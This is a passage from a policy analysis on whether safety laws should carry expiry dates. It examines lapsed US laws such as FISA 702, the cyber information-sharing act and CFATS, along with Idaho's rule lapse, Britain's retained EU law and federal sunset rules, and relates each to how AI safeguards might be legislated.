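The 2026 debate was partly about whether the government should need a warrant to search Americans' messages, which is the kind of argument Lauenroth hopes an expiry date will produce. Representative Thomas Massie and other Republicans blocked extensions that lacked a warrant rule. But much of the bargaining had nothing to do with surveillance. On 17 June, five days after the lapse, President Trump wrote that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his voter identification bill. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that urgency had faded by mid-July, partly because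 collection was continuing. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law, but it had still not done so by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

Even a successful renewal takes up time that Congress could spend on something else. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* notes that a bill that only changes a date must still pass both chambers. In May 2015, three temporary surveillance provisions expired after ten days of filibusters and failed votes in the Senate, and Congress passed a replacement two days later. A lapse also creates legal doubt. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that some lawmakers feared communications companies would go to court rather than keep handing over data, although advocates on all sides expected such challenges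 to fail. Avoiding a lapsed testing rule would be much easier for an AI company, because it could simply stop testing.

### Returning power to the legislature

Lauenroth also argues that expiry dates stop a president from using the veto to keep a power. The president can veto the repeal of a permanent power, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If the power expires, the president has to persuade Congress to renew it. Lauenroth writes that a simple majority can then end the power, but because of the filibuster, 41 senators are enough to block renewal.

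Lauenroth applies this to the law that authorised the Iraq war in 2002. In 2020 the Senate voted 55 to 45, and the House 227 to 186, for a resolution against using force on Iran without Congress's approval. President Trump vetoed it. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the Iraq authorisation, with President Biden's support, but the Senate never voted on the repeal. He argues that if the authorisation had been due to expire at the end of that year, the House vote alone would have ended it.

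That assumes representatives would have voted the same way if the consequences had been different. Lauenroth himself expects otherwise in a similar case. He thinks Congress would have been under enormous pressure to renew the 2001 authorisation for the war on terrorism in a revised form if it had been about to expire in 2014. His account of Section 702 has a related weakness. He notes that the 2018 and 2024 renewals passed with less than two-thirds of each chamber, so Congress might not have been able to override a veto of the privacy protections. The size of the majority matters only if the president would have vetoed the protections as a separate bill, which nobody can know.

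The case for expiry dates is still sound for presidential powers. Lauenroth gives four reasons these powers tend to grow: courts defer to the president on national security, members of Congress avoid risky votes, presidents guard their authority, and secrecy hides how officials use it. An expiry date helps with all of these except the courts' deference. The same reasons would support an expiry date on a law that let the government use AI for surveillance.

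If a rule for AI developers has an expiry date, its supporters, rather than the president, have to ask for renewal, and a president who dislikes the rule can veto the renewal. Hamilton wanted army funding to expire because he thought a permanent army was dangerous. His argument supports expiry dates on dangerous things, but an expiry date on a safeguard would require the people who want protection to rebuild their majority every few years.

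Kysar also argues that the constant threat of expiry lets Congress extract more "rents" from interest groups, meaning benefits such as campaign donations that lawmakers gain from their control over policy. A company that depends on an expiring tax break has to defend it at every deadline, but if an AI safeguard were expiring, the industry would probably lobby to let it lapse. Large developers can afford to do that each time, while an advocacy group that won the first vote with a burst of public attention may not be able to attract it again.

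### Getting a disputed law passed

Even people who dislike sunset clauses may accept one to get a bill passed. Opponents know that a law that lasts only five years will do less harm, and that they will have another chance to fight it. Gersen describes a sunset clause as spreading the work of passing a law over time, with some done now and the rest at renewal.

Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel looked for this effect in a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Underhill and Ayres report that 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit, because bills to extend popular programmes often have end dates and would probably pass anyway. Fagan and Bilgel used a statistical model and estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raises its chance of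 passing by about 60%. If that is a relative increase, it would turn a 5% chance into 8%.

Underhill and Ayres tested the idea with a randomised experiment in autumn 2019. They recruited 1,639 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read about one proposed law, either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The law took a liberal, neutral or conservative approach. The liberal overdose law would have legalised supervised places to use drugs, and the conservative one would have raised penalties for possession.

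The researchers also varied whether and how the law would expire. One version had no sunset clause. Another would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The third, with a conditional sunset, would expire after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Combined with the other variations, this made eighteen groups of about 91 people each, who rated their support on a seven-point scale.

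Across the whole sample, sunset clauses made almost no difference. After adjusting for the topic and political slant of the law, the ordinary clause changed average support by −0.003 points and the conditional one by 0.056, both far too small to distinguish from zero. The results differed by politics, however:

| Who rated which law | No sunset | Ordinary sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
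| Liberals on conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives on liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals on liberal laws | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives on conservative laws | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals' support for conservative laws rose by about 0.6 points with either clause, a statistically significant increase, but conservatives' support for liberal laws didn't rise. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because one side compromises and gets nothing in return.

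The evidence for that asymmetry is thin. The two sides' responses differ by about 0.7 points, and Underhill and Ayres's published standard errors imply that a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The groups in the table had only 51 to 106 people each, and the researchers warn that the study was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. They also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. There is better evidence that sunset clauses increased support for conservative laws overall, and the table shows higher support among both conservatives and liberals.

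Members of Congress may also respond differently from people on Mechanical Turk. The sunset clauses had no detectable effect on the most liberal Democrats or the most conservative Republicans, and politicians are probably closer to those groups than to the average respondent. Neither topic in the experiment resembles AI. Still, the results give Democrats little reason to think that a sunset clause would win over the four or more Republican senators they will need next year, at least if those senators see AI regulation as a liberal cause.

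If a sunset clause does decide whether an AI bill passes, the bill's supporters should usually accept the clause, since five years of protection are better than none. But temporary laws still have costs. Kysar argues that they make it hard for companies and public bodies to plan. Underhill and Ayres cite renewable energy, where expiring tax credits may have discouraged long-term investment. An AI testing laboratory also needs equipment and specialists, and few people will leave a secure job for one that might end in three years.

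### What happened in the states

Under state sunset laws, legislatures have had decades of practice reviewing agencies that faced closure. In Kearney's survey, states that stopped the reviews complained that they took too much money and time and drew intense lobbying from affected interests. Few citizens took part, and the reviews closed fewer agencies than supporters had expected. These complaints closely match Kysar's objections, but most states that passed sunset laws kept them.

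Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt reach a more favourable conclusion in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), a study of state economies from 1963 to 2022. They used two main methods. Difference-in-differences compares income changes in states that adopted a sunset law with changes over the same years in states that had not. The synthetic control method estimates what would have happened in a single state without the law, using a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the law.

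In Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, states that adopted sunset laws had about 27% higher output per person within ten years, or roughly $9,000 after inflation. The gains tapered off after about five years. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* gives a range of 27% to 60% for laws that subject agencies to review. Some groups of states showed small or negative effects, and the average shrank considerably when Jones and Quandt left out states that had no good match.

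Jones and Quandt looked separately at sunset laws for regulations. Tennessee has had an unusually strict one since 1991, under which a new administrative rule expires within a year unless the legislature renews it. Tennessee's output per person was about $3,000 higher than that of its synthetic control, and the gain lasted until the end of the study. New Hampshire and Utah had positive but inconclusive results, and Idaho's reset of its rulebook was too recent to judge. They conclude that sunset laws work when expiry is credible, meaning that agencies and rules really do end if legislators don't act. Quandt therefore recommends requiring a vote for every renewal and avoiding automatic extensions.

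The 27% estimate is hard to believe. It would mean that reviewing state agencies added about 2.4 percentage points to growth every year for a decade, more than doubling the usual American rate of around 2%. Most states adopted their laws within a few years of each other, so anything else that helped those states' economies in the late 1970s and 1980s could look like an effect of the reviews. The conclusion about credibility relies heavily on Tennessee, which has a stricter rule but an estimated gain only a third of the average for agency reviews. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods, but it doesn't suggest that stricter expiry rules bring larger gains. Quandt is the research director of the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset reform.

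Even if the estimates are right, they measure economic growth, not safety. A state that lets a costly safety rule expire might grow faster for years before it has an accident the rule would have prevented. Jones and Quandt think most of the gain came from clearing a backlog of low-value agencies and rules, and AI oversight is too new to have much of a backlog. Their advice about credibility is also awkward for anyone who wants a safeguard to last, because a threat of expiry is credible only if the safeguard might really end.

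### The missing evidence on safety

No study has measured whether expiring safeguards leave people safer or less safe than permanent ones. Researchers would have to compare similar dangers under both kinds of law and count deaths, injuries or other harm over many years. The comparison is harder because legislatures tend to put sunset clauses on laws that already face opposition. Expiring safeguards might therefore do badly because of that opposition rather than the clause.

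Researchers may be able to avoid this problem by studying Tennessee, where a one-year limit applies to new rules in general, not just disputed ones. They could compare workplace injuries or pollution there with those in similar states whose rules don't expire. The effects of expiry would be harder to measure for AI because the accidents that matter most would be rare, so a safeguard could lapse for years without visibly changing the number of people harmed.

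Companies may also take time to change their behaviour after a law lapses. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can continue to influence how organisations behave after it expires, including in ways that never depended on enforcement. An AI developer that had built a testing team to comply with a law might keep the team after the law lapsed because its engineers had come to rely on the results, or it might cut the team in the next budget.

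## What happens when a safety law or mandate reaches its expiry date?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to make companies quicker to warn one another, and the government, about attacks on computer networks. A bank that spots a malicious website, for example, can pass on the address so that others can block it. Sharing is voluntary, and before the law companies had reasons not to share. Exchanging information with rivals could break antitrust law, customers could sue over how a company monitored its network, and whatever a company sent to an agency could become public.

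The law removed these risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), it protects companies from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over monitoring, defending their systems and sharing what they find. It also exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure rules. In return, companies must strip out personal details. When the law expires, these protections end, and a company that wants to share information has to rely on its lawyers' reading of older laws.

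Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025 as much of the government ran out of money. It restored the law about six weeks later, when it reopened the government with *Public Law 119-37* (2025). That extension lasted only as long as the new funding, which ran out after 30 January 2026. This second funding gap ended on 3 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, and Congress extended the sharing law that day to 30 September 2026.

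President Trump signed another stopgap funding bill on 2 September (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). The bill moved the cyber information-sharing law's expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap that would extend the law (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*). After ten years without a renewal vote, the law has had extensions of eleven weeks, eight months and ten weeks.

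### Why broad support was not enough

Almost everyone involved wants a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it to 2035. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the matching Senate committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would do the same. President Trump's cybersecurity officials have asked Congress for a straightforward extension. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked for ten more years in November 2026.

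The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee. In 2025 he cancelled a meeting at which, Peters said, the committee was due to consider a renewal. He has also objected to adding a long extension to the yearly defence bill. Only the House version of this year's bill contains a ten-year extension. The short extensions passed because they were part of funding bills, which Paul's committee does not write.

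Paul wants a ban on government attempts to restrict speech in return for his support. He told Roll Call that his amendment would make it illegal to send "the FBI to Twitter headquarters" to threaten the company. He objects mainly to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tried during the Biden administration to influence how social media companies handled posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech. The sharing law has the same initials as the agency, and Peters has accused Paul of conflating the two.

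If the sharing law were permanent, Paul would need 60 senators to pass his amendment. Because the law expires, he can ask for the amendment in exchange for renewal. Romer and Rosenthal described this kind of bargaining over a bad fallback. Paul says he has had the amendment for more than two years, but his talks with Peters have produced no agreement. The stopgaps probably weaken his position, since the other side can keep most of the law's benefits without conceding anything.

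A new committee chair may settle the matter. Democrats take over the Senate in January, and Matishak reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters' ten-year bills, is expected to lead the committee.

### Did companies share less?

CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) concludes that information sharing slowed but did not collapse during the law's first lapse. The security chief of Health-ISAC, through which health organisations exchange warnings, saw companies become less willing to share threats with the federal government. Federal agencies also seemed to be sending back less information. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said companies were consulting lawyers more often before sharing anything.

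Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a similar exchange for security companies, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That effect would be easy to miss, because an exchange's existing members can't see the companies that never joined.

These impressions come from people who favour renewal, and none is backed by a count of warnings before and after the lapse. The cause is also hard to identify because the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, when agencies would have sent out less information anyway. Daniel attributes a decline in CISA's alerts over the past year to cuts in its staff and budget. The six-week lapse probably did modest harm to established sharing arrangements, which companies had built over ten years and expected to have legal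 cover for again soon. A lapse that companies expected to be permanent could do more harm.

The expiry date was also supposed to make Congress update the law, but so far it has not. The Congressional Research Service points out that the law's definitions do not explicitly cover the control systems of power plants and pipelines, or devices such as home routers, which attackers now target. They also do not mention AI. Daniel wants Congress to renew the law unchanged for a few years and use that time to add coverage of threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another model on its answers. The business groups argue that speed matters more now because AI systems can find and exploit a weakness before defenders know about it. These are good reasons to review the law, but for more than a year Congress has been arguing about the expiry date and Paul's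 amendment.

### The chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) lapsed in July 2023, and Congress has not brought them back. The Department of Homeland Security had set up the programme in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing up a plant. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, or 7% of the country's chemical facilities. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering areas such as fences, cybersecurity and background checks. Inspectors were to visit every two years and could order a plant to fix any problems they found.

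Congress had extended the programme four times. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for two more years. The next day, with one day left, Peters asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Paul said he would let the programme continue if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have required a check of whether each new bill repeated an existing programme. Peters objected to the addition, saying several committees had concerns about that bill. Paul then objected to the extension, and the Senate soon left for its summer break.

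The CFATS bill would very likely have had 60 votes in the Senate, given its margin in the House, but it failed because overcoming a filibuster can take days and the Senate had only one day left. That close to a deadline, all 100 senators must agree, not just 60. The gridlock interval described earlier leaves this out because it assumes a bill fails only if a pivotal lawmaker dislikes it.

Paul's objections were serious. He made the standard argument for sunset clauses, complaining that the committee had held no hearing on the programme since its last renewal and that Congress tends to "reauthorize things without ever examining whether they work". He also cited a 2021 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains that the study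 compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found that six had some overlapping requirements. The study also found possible gaps at sites that CFATS did not cover.

Regulated companies such as Dow and BASF supported a five-year renewal of the rules, as did the main chemical trade groups. Paul argued that big companies like regulation because it keeps out smaller competitors. He predicted that plants would keep their fences and barbed wire without any federal rule, since they have investments to protect and insurers to satisfy.

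He may be right about fences, but a plant cannot check its workers against the government's terrorist watchlist, because only the government can search it. In interviews for GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, CISA officials, three trade associations and six companies all said that losing this vetting was the most serious result of the lapse. Nine private organisations are a small sample, but the companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of a federal requirement they no longer had to meet.

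Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) reported, using CISA's figures, that the lapse had stopped about 160 inspections and the vetting of about 9,000 new names each month. In the first four months, plants had to decide whether to give about 36,000 employees access without vetting, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. Murray, a CISA official, told the publication that the agency would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist in that time if vetting had continued.

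Later figures allow a rough check of that claim. The vetting programme ran for about eight years, covered about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. Based on the number of people vetted, 36,000 names would contain about one match, with about a 60% chance of at least one. Based on the length of the programme, four months would bring about half a match, with about a 40% chance of at least one. Murray's "likely" was therefore at the high end of these estimates. By the second method, the programme would have found about five more people between the lapse and December 2026. A name on the watchlist does not prove a plot, but the vetting cost only about $500,000 a year.

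### What was left of the programme

CISA lost its legal powers under CFATS overnight, but its expertise took longer to disappear. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors kept their jobs and moved to work that was voluntary for plants. ChemLock, the programme that replaced CFATS, lets a plant ask for a free security assessment or training exercise.

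The replacement, ChemLock, then shrank too. The administration's 2026 budget request gave the "sunsetting" of CFATS as a reason to cut inspectors and eliminate ChemLock (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). ChemLock still exists, but GAO found that CISA had stopped most of its on-site assessments. Chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. The administration was cutting staff across the agency, so the lapse was not the only cause, but a programme with no legal duties is easy to cut. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

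CISA has never assessed how the lapse of CFATS affected security. GAO tried to examine the old inspection records and found that the agency no longer keeps them in a usable form. If Congress ever considers reviving CFATS, much of the evidence for judging whether it is worthwhile will be missing. Similar evidence could be lost if an AI testing body lapsed, since its records of earlier models would be the baseline for judging later ones.

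GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to voluntarily have their workers vetted. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, noting that it no longer has the legal framework the old programme relied on.

### An ending that both parties wanted

The independent counsel law expired on 30 June 1999 because hardly anyone in Congress would defend it. Under the law, a three-judge panel chose an outside prosecutor after the attorney general reported grounds for an investigation. The attorney general could remove the prosecutor only for good cause.

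Republicans turned against the independent counsel law during Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and they helped block its renewal in 1992. Congress revived it in 1994. Democrats then turned against it during Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. By 1999, both the Justice Department and Starr opposed renewal.

The independent counsel law is the best case here for a sunset clause. Congress had two decades of experience with the law, and prosecutors had used it to investigate officials from both parties. Letting it expire also meant that members didn't have to vote to abolish a check on corruption, which would have been awkward to explain to voters. The law allowed prosecutors to finish cases they had already begun, and one of them, David Barrett, continued until 2006.

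When the law expired, a Justice Department regulation replaced it. The regulation lets the attorney general decide whether a special counsel is needed, appoint one, and remove that person for misconduct or other good cause. Robert Mueller investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election under this regulation. Special counsels can still investigate, but the decision to start an investigation now belongs entirely to an official whom the president appoints and can dismiss.

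### An ending that took one vote

The United Nations Security Council set up a panel of experts in 2009 to monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The eight experts investigated smuggling, weapons sales and cybertheft, and published regular reports. The Council had to renew their mandate every year, which required at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. It did so every year through 2023.

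On 28 March 2024, thirteen members of the UN Security Council voted to renew the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal, so the panel closed at the end of April. Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions, and other members had refused. Russia was also under scrutiny itself, because the panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was shipping weapons to it.

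The sanctions have no expiry date and remained in force. To lift them, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France. To end the monitoring, it needed only its own vote. The same fifteen countries controlled both decisions, so this is about as clean a comparison of the two defaults as politics offers. (The snapback in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the burden, so that a veto could bring sanctions back.)

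Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed a replacement called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team operates outside the UN, so Russia cannot veto its work, but the team also does not speak for the Security Council.

| Safeguard | Who had to act | Who blocked renewal | Was the end intended? | What replaced it |
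|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Congress and the president | Paul, as committee chair, blocked a long renewal | No | Short extensions of the same law |
| CFATS | Congress and the president | Paul, by objecting to a quick vote | Not by most of Congress; Paul offered to let it continue for a price | Voluntary help, later cut back |
| Independent counsel law | Congress and the president | Nobody needed to | Yes, by both parties | A Justice Department regulation |
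| North Korea panel | Nine Council members, with no veto | Russia | Yes, by Russia | A team of eleven countries outside the UN |

In three of the four cases, a large majority wanted the safeguard to continue. All four replacements are weaker or less secure than the originals.

### Programmes that outlive their authorisations

Congress often funds programmes and agencies whose authorisations have expired, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (28 August 2026) counts 1,447 funding authorisations that expired before fiscal year 2026 began and links 512 of them to $494 billion in funding for that year. Another 308 were due to expire before the year ended. Two years earlier, the office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* counted 1,264 expired authorisations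 and $516 billion in related funding. About half of those authorisations had expired at least ten years before, the oldest in 1980.

The budget office identified funding for only about 35% of the 1,447 expired authorisations in its 2026 count. Some of the others may draw on funds it could not trace, and some may have ended, so the count does not show how many programmes survive. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) describes all the authorisations in the 2025 count as funded programmes, but says analysts could not tell how much money 869 of them received.

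CFATS also had money after it lapsed, and its inspectors were still paid, but they could no longer enter a plant without an invitation. The lapse had ended the programme's legal powers, which funding cannot replace, whereas a programme keeps those powers if only its spending authorisation expires.

The wording of a sunset clause matters a great deal for an AI safeguard. NIST needs only staff and a budget to keep developing voluntary AI standards, but an agency that tests companies' models against their wishes also needs the power to compel access. If that power expired, the agency could keep its laboratory and staff but could test only what companies chose to hand over.

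### Why these cases give no failure rate

Reporters write about laws that lapse, but seldom about those that Congress renews on time in a long spending bill. This section includes these four cases because they ended, so they can show how a safeguard fails but not how often safeguards fail. Even these cases include many renewals. The Security Council renewed the North Korea panel fourteen times, Congress extended CFATS four times, and the independent counsel law survived its first two deadlines.

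Attention could also bias the picture the other way, because famous laws have defenders who will rescue them, while minor ones can expire unnoticed. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger. To measure the failure rate, researchers would need a list of expiry dates drawn up before the outcomes were known, and the Clerk of the House could not compile an authoritative one for the whole government. A single field would be more manageable. The Congressional Research Service already lists the health provisions due to expire in each Congress, and researchers could check whether Congress renewed, changed or let expire each item on an old list.

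## What happened when existing rules were switched from staying to expiring?

A fair test of expiry dates would take existing rules, keep their wording and change only what happens if nobody acts. This would separate the effect of an expiry date from the effect of a law's opponents. Idaho and the United Kingdom have come close to running such a test, and the US federal government has come close twice.

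The test is imperfect because most of the politicians involved also wanted fewer rules and would probably have cut some under any default. The British plan and one of the American ones never took effect, so they show only how officials prepared for many rules to expire at once.

### Idaho's missing vote

Idaho's agencies write administrative rules, which fill in the details of state statutes and have the force of law. All of these rules expire on 1 July each year unless the legislature extends them. According to *Idaho administrative rules republished* (Idaho Governor's Office, 2019), legislators had always extended them with a single "going-home" bill at the end of the session. The legal default was expiry, but this routine vote made the rules permanent in practice.

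In 2019 the legislature went home without passing the renewal bill because the two chambers disagreed about how to review rules, not about the rules' content. A rule could survive legislative review with the approval of just one chamber. The House wanted to require both, as Davlin (2019) reported, but the Senate disagreed. In the last moments of the session the House sent the bill to a committee, which killed it. NFIB (2019), a small-business lobby, called this a bombshell "which no one saw coming".

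The House had wanted more control over rules, but the lapse gave that control to Governor Brad Little. He could reissue any rule as a temporary one, or end it by doing nothing. At the start of the year the rulebook had 736 chapters, 8,278 pages and at least 72,000 restrictions, according to *Governor Little proposes to cut and simplify one-third of all rule chapters* (Idaho Governor's Office, 2019). Little proposed to let 139 whole chapters and parts of 79 others expire, and to simplify 31 more.

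In June, Governor Little republished 595 chapters of rules, 81% of the original number, in an 8,334-page bulletin (Idaho Education News, *Little republishes administrative rules*, 2019). The bulletin was longer than the old rulebook, but it also told the public how to comment on each set of rules, so its length doesn't show how much text Idaho cut. The US Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) puts the total cut at more than 19,000 restrictions, about a quarter of the original number.

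There is no sign that Idaho lost an important safety rule. Little promised to reissue whatever rules were needed to protect the public, and his staff posted a list of what they planned to do with each rule. Nearly all the public comments asked for more cuts. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the public had only three weeks to comment, and the people a rule protects are less likely to know about it than the businesses that must follow it.

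Idaho was also well prepared. Its agencies had started reviewing their rules a few months earlier, under an order Little issued soon after taking office, and the state had a complete published rulebook to work from. Some people had hoped for a much bigger cut. Hoffman (2019), writing for a free-market group in *Legislature's inaction on agency regs may be its greatest accomplishment*, welcomed the lapse and hoped many of the rules would never return.

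### Britain tries to list its laws

When the UK left the European Union, it kept the EU law then in force so that businesses and courts would not face sudden gaps. In 2022, Liz Truss's government introduced a bill to end this "retained EU law" on 31 December 2023, although it had no complete list of the laws involved. According to Freshfields' *Retained EU law* (2023), the bill covered, with some exceptions, all the regulations that British ministers had made to carry out EU law and all the EU legislation that had applied directly. To save a law, ministers would have to make a new regulation preserving it.

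Officials kept finding more laws. Published totals still differed widely in May 2023. *Government Drops Unworkable REUL Bill Sunset Clause* (2023), from the ecologists' professional body CIEEM, reported over 2,000, while The Independent (2023) reported 4,800. Critics, including industry groups, environmental campaigners and lawyers, warned that important laws could disappear by default. They also doubted that officials could review so many in time, according to Cedrec's *Deadline to scrap retained EU legislation ditched by UK government* (2023).

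On 10 May 2023 Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, abandoned the blanket expiry. She said the programme had become more about preserving EU laws to reduce legal risk than about reforming them. She proposed instead to list about 600 laws that would expire on the original date and keep the rest. Legal Action Group's *Sunset clause removed from Retained EU Law Bill* (2023) adds that two other bills would repeal about 500 more. Together, these two groups made up 23% of the 4,800 laws.

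The next day, Badenoch called the amendment "a technical change" in Hansard's *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill Debate* (2023). It was technical in form, but it reversed the burden of action. If officials had overlooked 2% of the 4,800 laws, the original bill would have ended those 96 laws without anyone deciding to end them, while the amended bill would have kept them all in force, including any useless ones.

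Whether it is worse to keep an unneeded rule or lose a needed one depends on the rule. A forgotten labelling rule might cost businesses a little money every year until somebody notices it. If a forgotten safety rule expired, people might not notice until there was an accident, and by then companies might have built equipment that did not meet it.

Jacob Rees-Mogg, who had drawn up the original bill, accused the prime minister of breaking a promise and said that "the blob", a nickname for officials who resist change, "has triumphed". Yet the amended plan kept about 77% of the laws, slightly less than the 81% of chapters that Idaho reissued. The figures measure different things, and the British list might have been shorter without the earlier threat of expiry. Still, they suggest that the default mattered less for rules officials had found and examined than for those they might have missed.

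### Too many health rules to review

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued a similar rule on 19 January 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term. Most of the department's regulations would expire unless staff reviewed them in time. Daily Intake's *SUNSET Rule Withdrawn* (2022) says the department would have had five years to review the older regulations, and would then have had to review them again every ten years. The rule covered regulations on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and on food and drugs.

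RISE Health's *HHS ends Trump's controversial SUNSET rule* counts more than 18,000 regulations. To review them all in five years, staff would have had to finish about 3,600 a year, or fourteen a working day. They could have reviewed related regulations together, but Crowell & Moring's *HHS Finalizes SUNSET Rule, Placing Thousands of Regulations at Risk of Invalidation* (2021) reports that the department expected to exempt only about 1% of the active parts of its rulebook.

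Opponents sued on 9 March 2021, thirteen days before the rule was due to take effect. The new administration postponed the rule twice, and the Department of Health and Human Services (2022) withdrew it in May 2022, before any regulation had expired under it. The department said its original analysis had significantly understated the resources the reviews would need. According to AAFP's *Administrative Simplification Win* (2022), family doctors had also objected that the work would take staff away from more urgent health problems during the Covid-19 pandemic.

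The economist James Broughel, whose research had informed that analysis, thought the benefits would far outweigh the costs. In *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas*, he argues that agencies often don't take reviews seriously unless there are consequences for skipping them. He also says that sunset reviews run smoothly in other states, such as New Jersey and Indiana, which have seven-year limits on their rules. But a state that has had such a limit for years can spread out its reviews, whereas the health department would have had to start with decades of accumulated rules.

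### Expiry dates for energy rules

President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order on energy rules. *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* directed ten federal agencies and offices to give their existing energy regulations an expiry date one year after a new "sunset rule" took effect. Before that date, an agency must ask the public about a regulation's costs and benefits. It can then extend the regulation for up to five years at a time, as often as it likes. If it does nothing, it must stop enforcing the regulation and remove it from the rulebook as far as the law allows.

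The White House fact sheet *Zero Based Regulatory Budgeting* (2025) stated the purpose openly: "If bureaucrats move slowly, the default is deregulation and free markets". But the order did not apply to permit systems that Congress had authorised, and agencies had to follow it only as far as existing law allowed. Agencies have used these two large exceptions heavily.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees gas pipelines and electricity markets between states, gave expiry dates to only 53 regulations. They included ten obsolete procedures and seventeen rules about parts of a gas law that Congress had already repealed, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025). *In Response to Executive Order, FERC Phases Out 53 Regulations* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, suggests that FERC kept the package small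 because bigger changes would have required a long public consultation. FERC later removed the expiry date from one regulation after a single objection. Unless extended, the other 52 were due to expire on 5 December 2026, the date given in Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Publishes Regulation Sunset Rules 10-21-25* (2025).

The Department of Energy missed the order's September 2025 deadline and published its rule in May 2026. It proposed expiry dates for 28 parts of its rulebook, 21 of them after one year and seven after five. The five-year parts cover matters such as worker safety and access to classified information. The department left out its main nuclear safety rules because they support the system that covers contractors' liability for nuclear accidents. Contractors might refuse to work for the department if those rules could expire. The programme that protects contractors' employees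 who report wrongdoing had no such commercial importance, and the department gave it one year.

The department expected little controversy, but it received enough objections to withdraw the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) describes one commenter's complaint that regulations could expire even if the department never held the public consultations it had promised. An identical proposal was still pending, with no date for a decision.

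No court appears to have ruled on the order. Agencies have mostly put expiry dates on rules that few people would sue to keep, and they have withdrawn some of the disputed dates themselves.

### The aircraft rule

One expiry date does affect a substantial safety rule. Since 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if someone deliberately crashed a large airliner into the plant. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) set no expiry date for the "vast majority" of the agency's regulations, mainly because they protect public safety or belong to its licensing system. Most of the rules it set to expire were duplicates or procedures that nobody used, but it also included the aircraft rule. The NRC said newer regulations covered much of the same risk and the extra safety no longer justified the cost.

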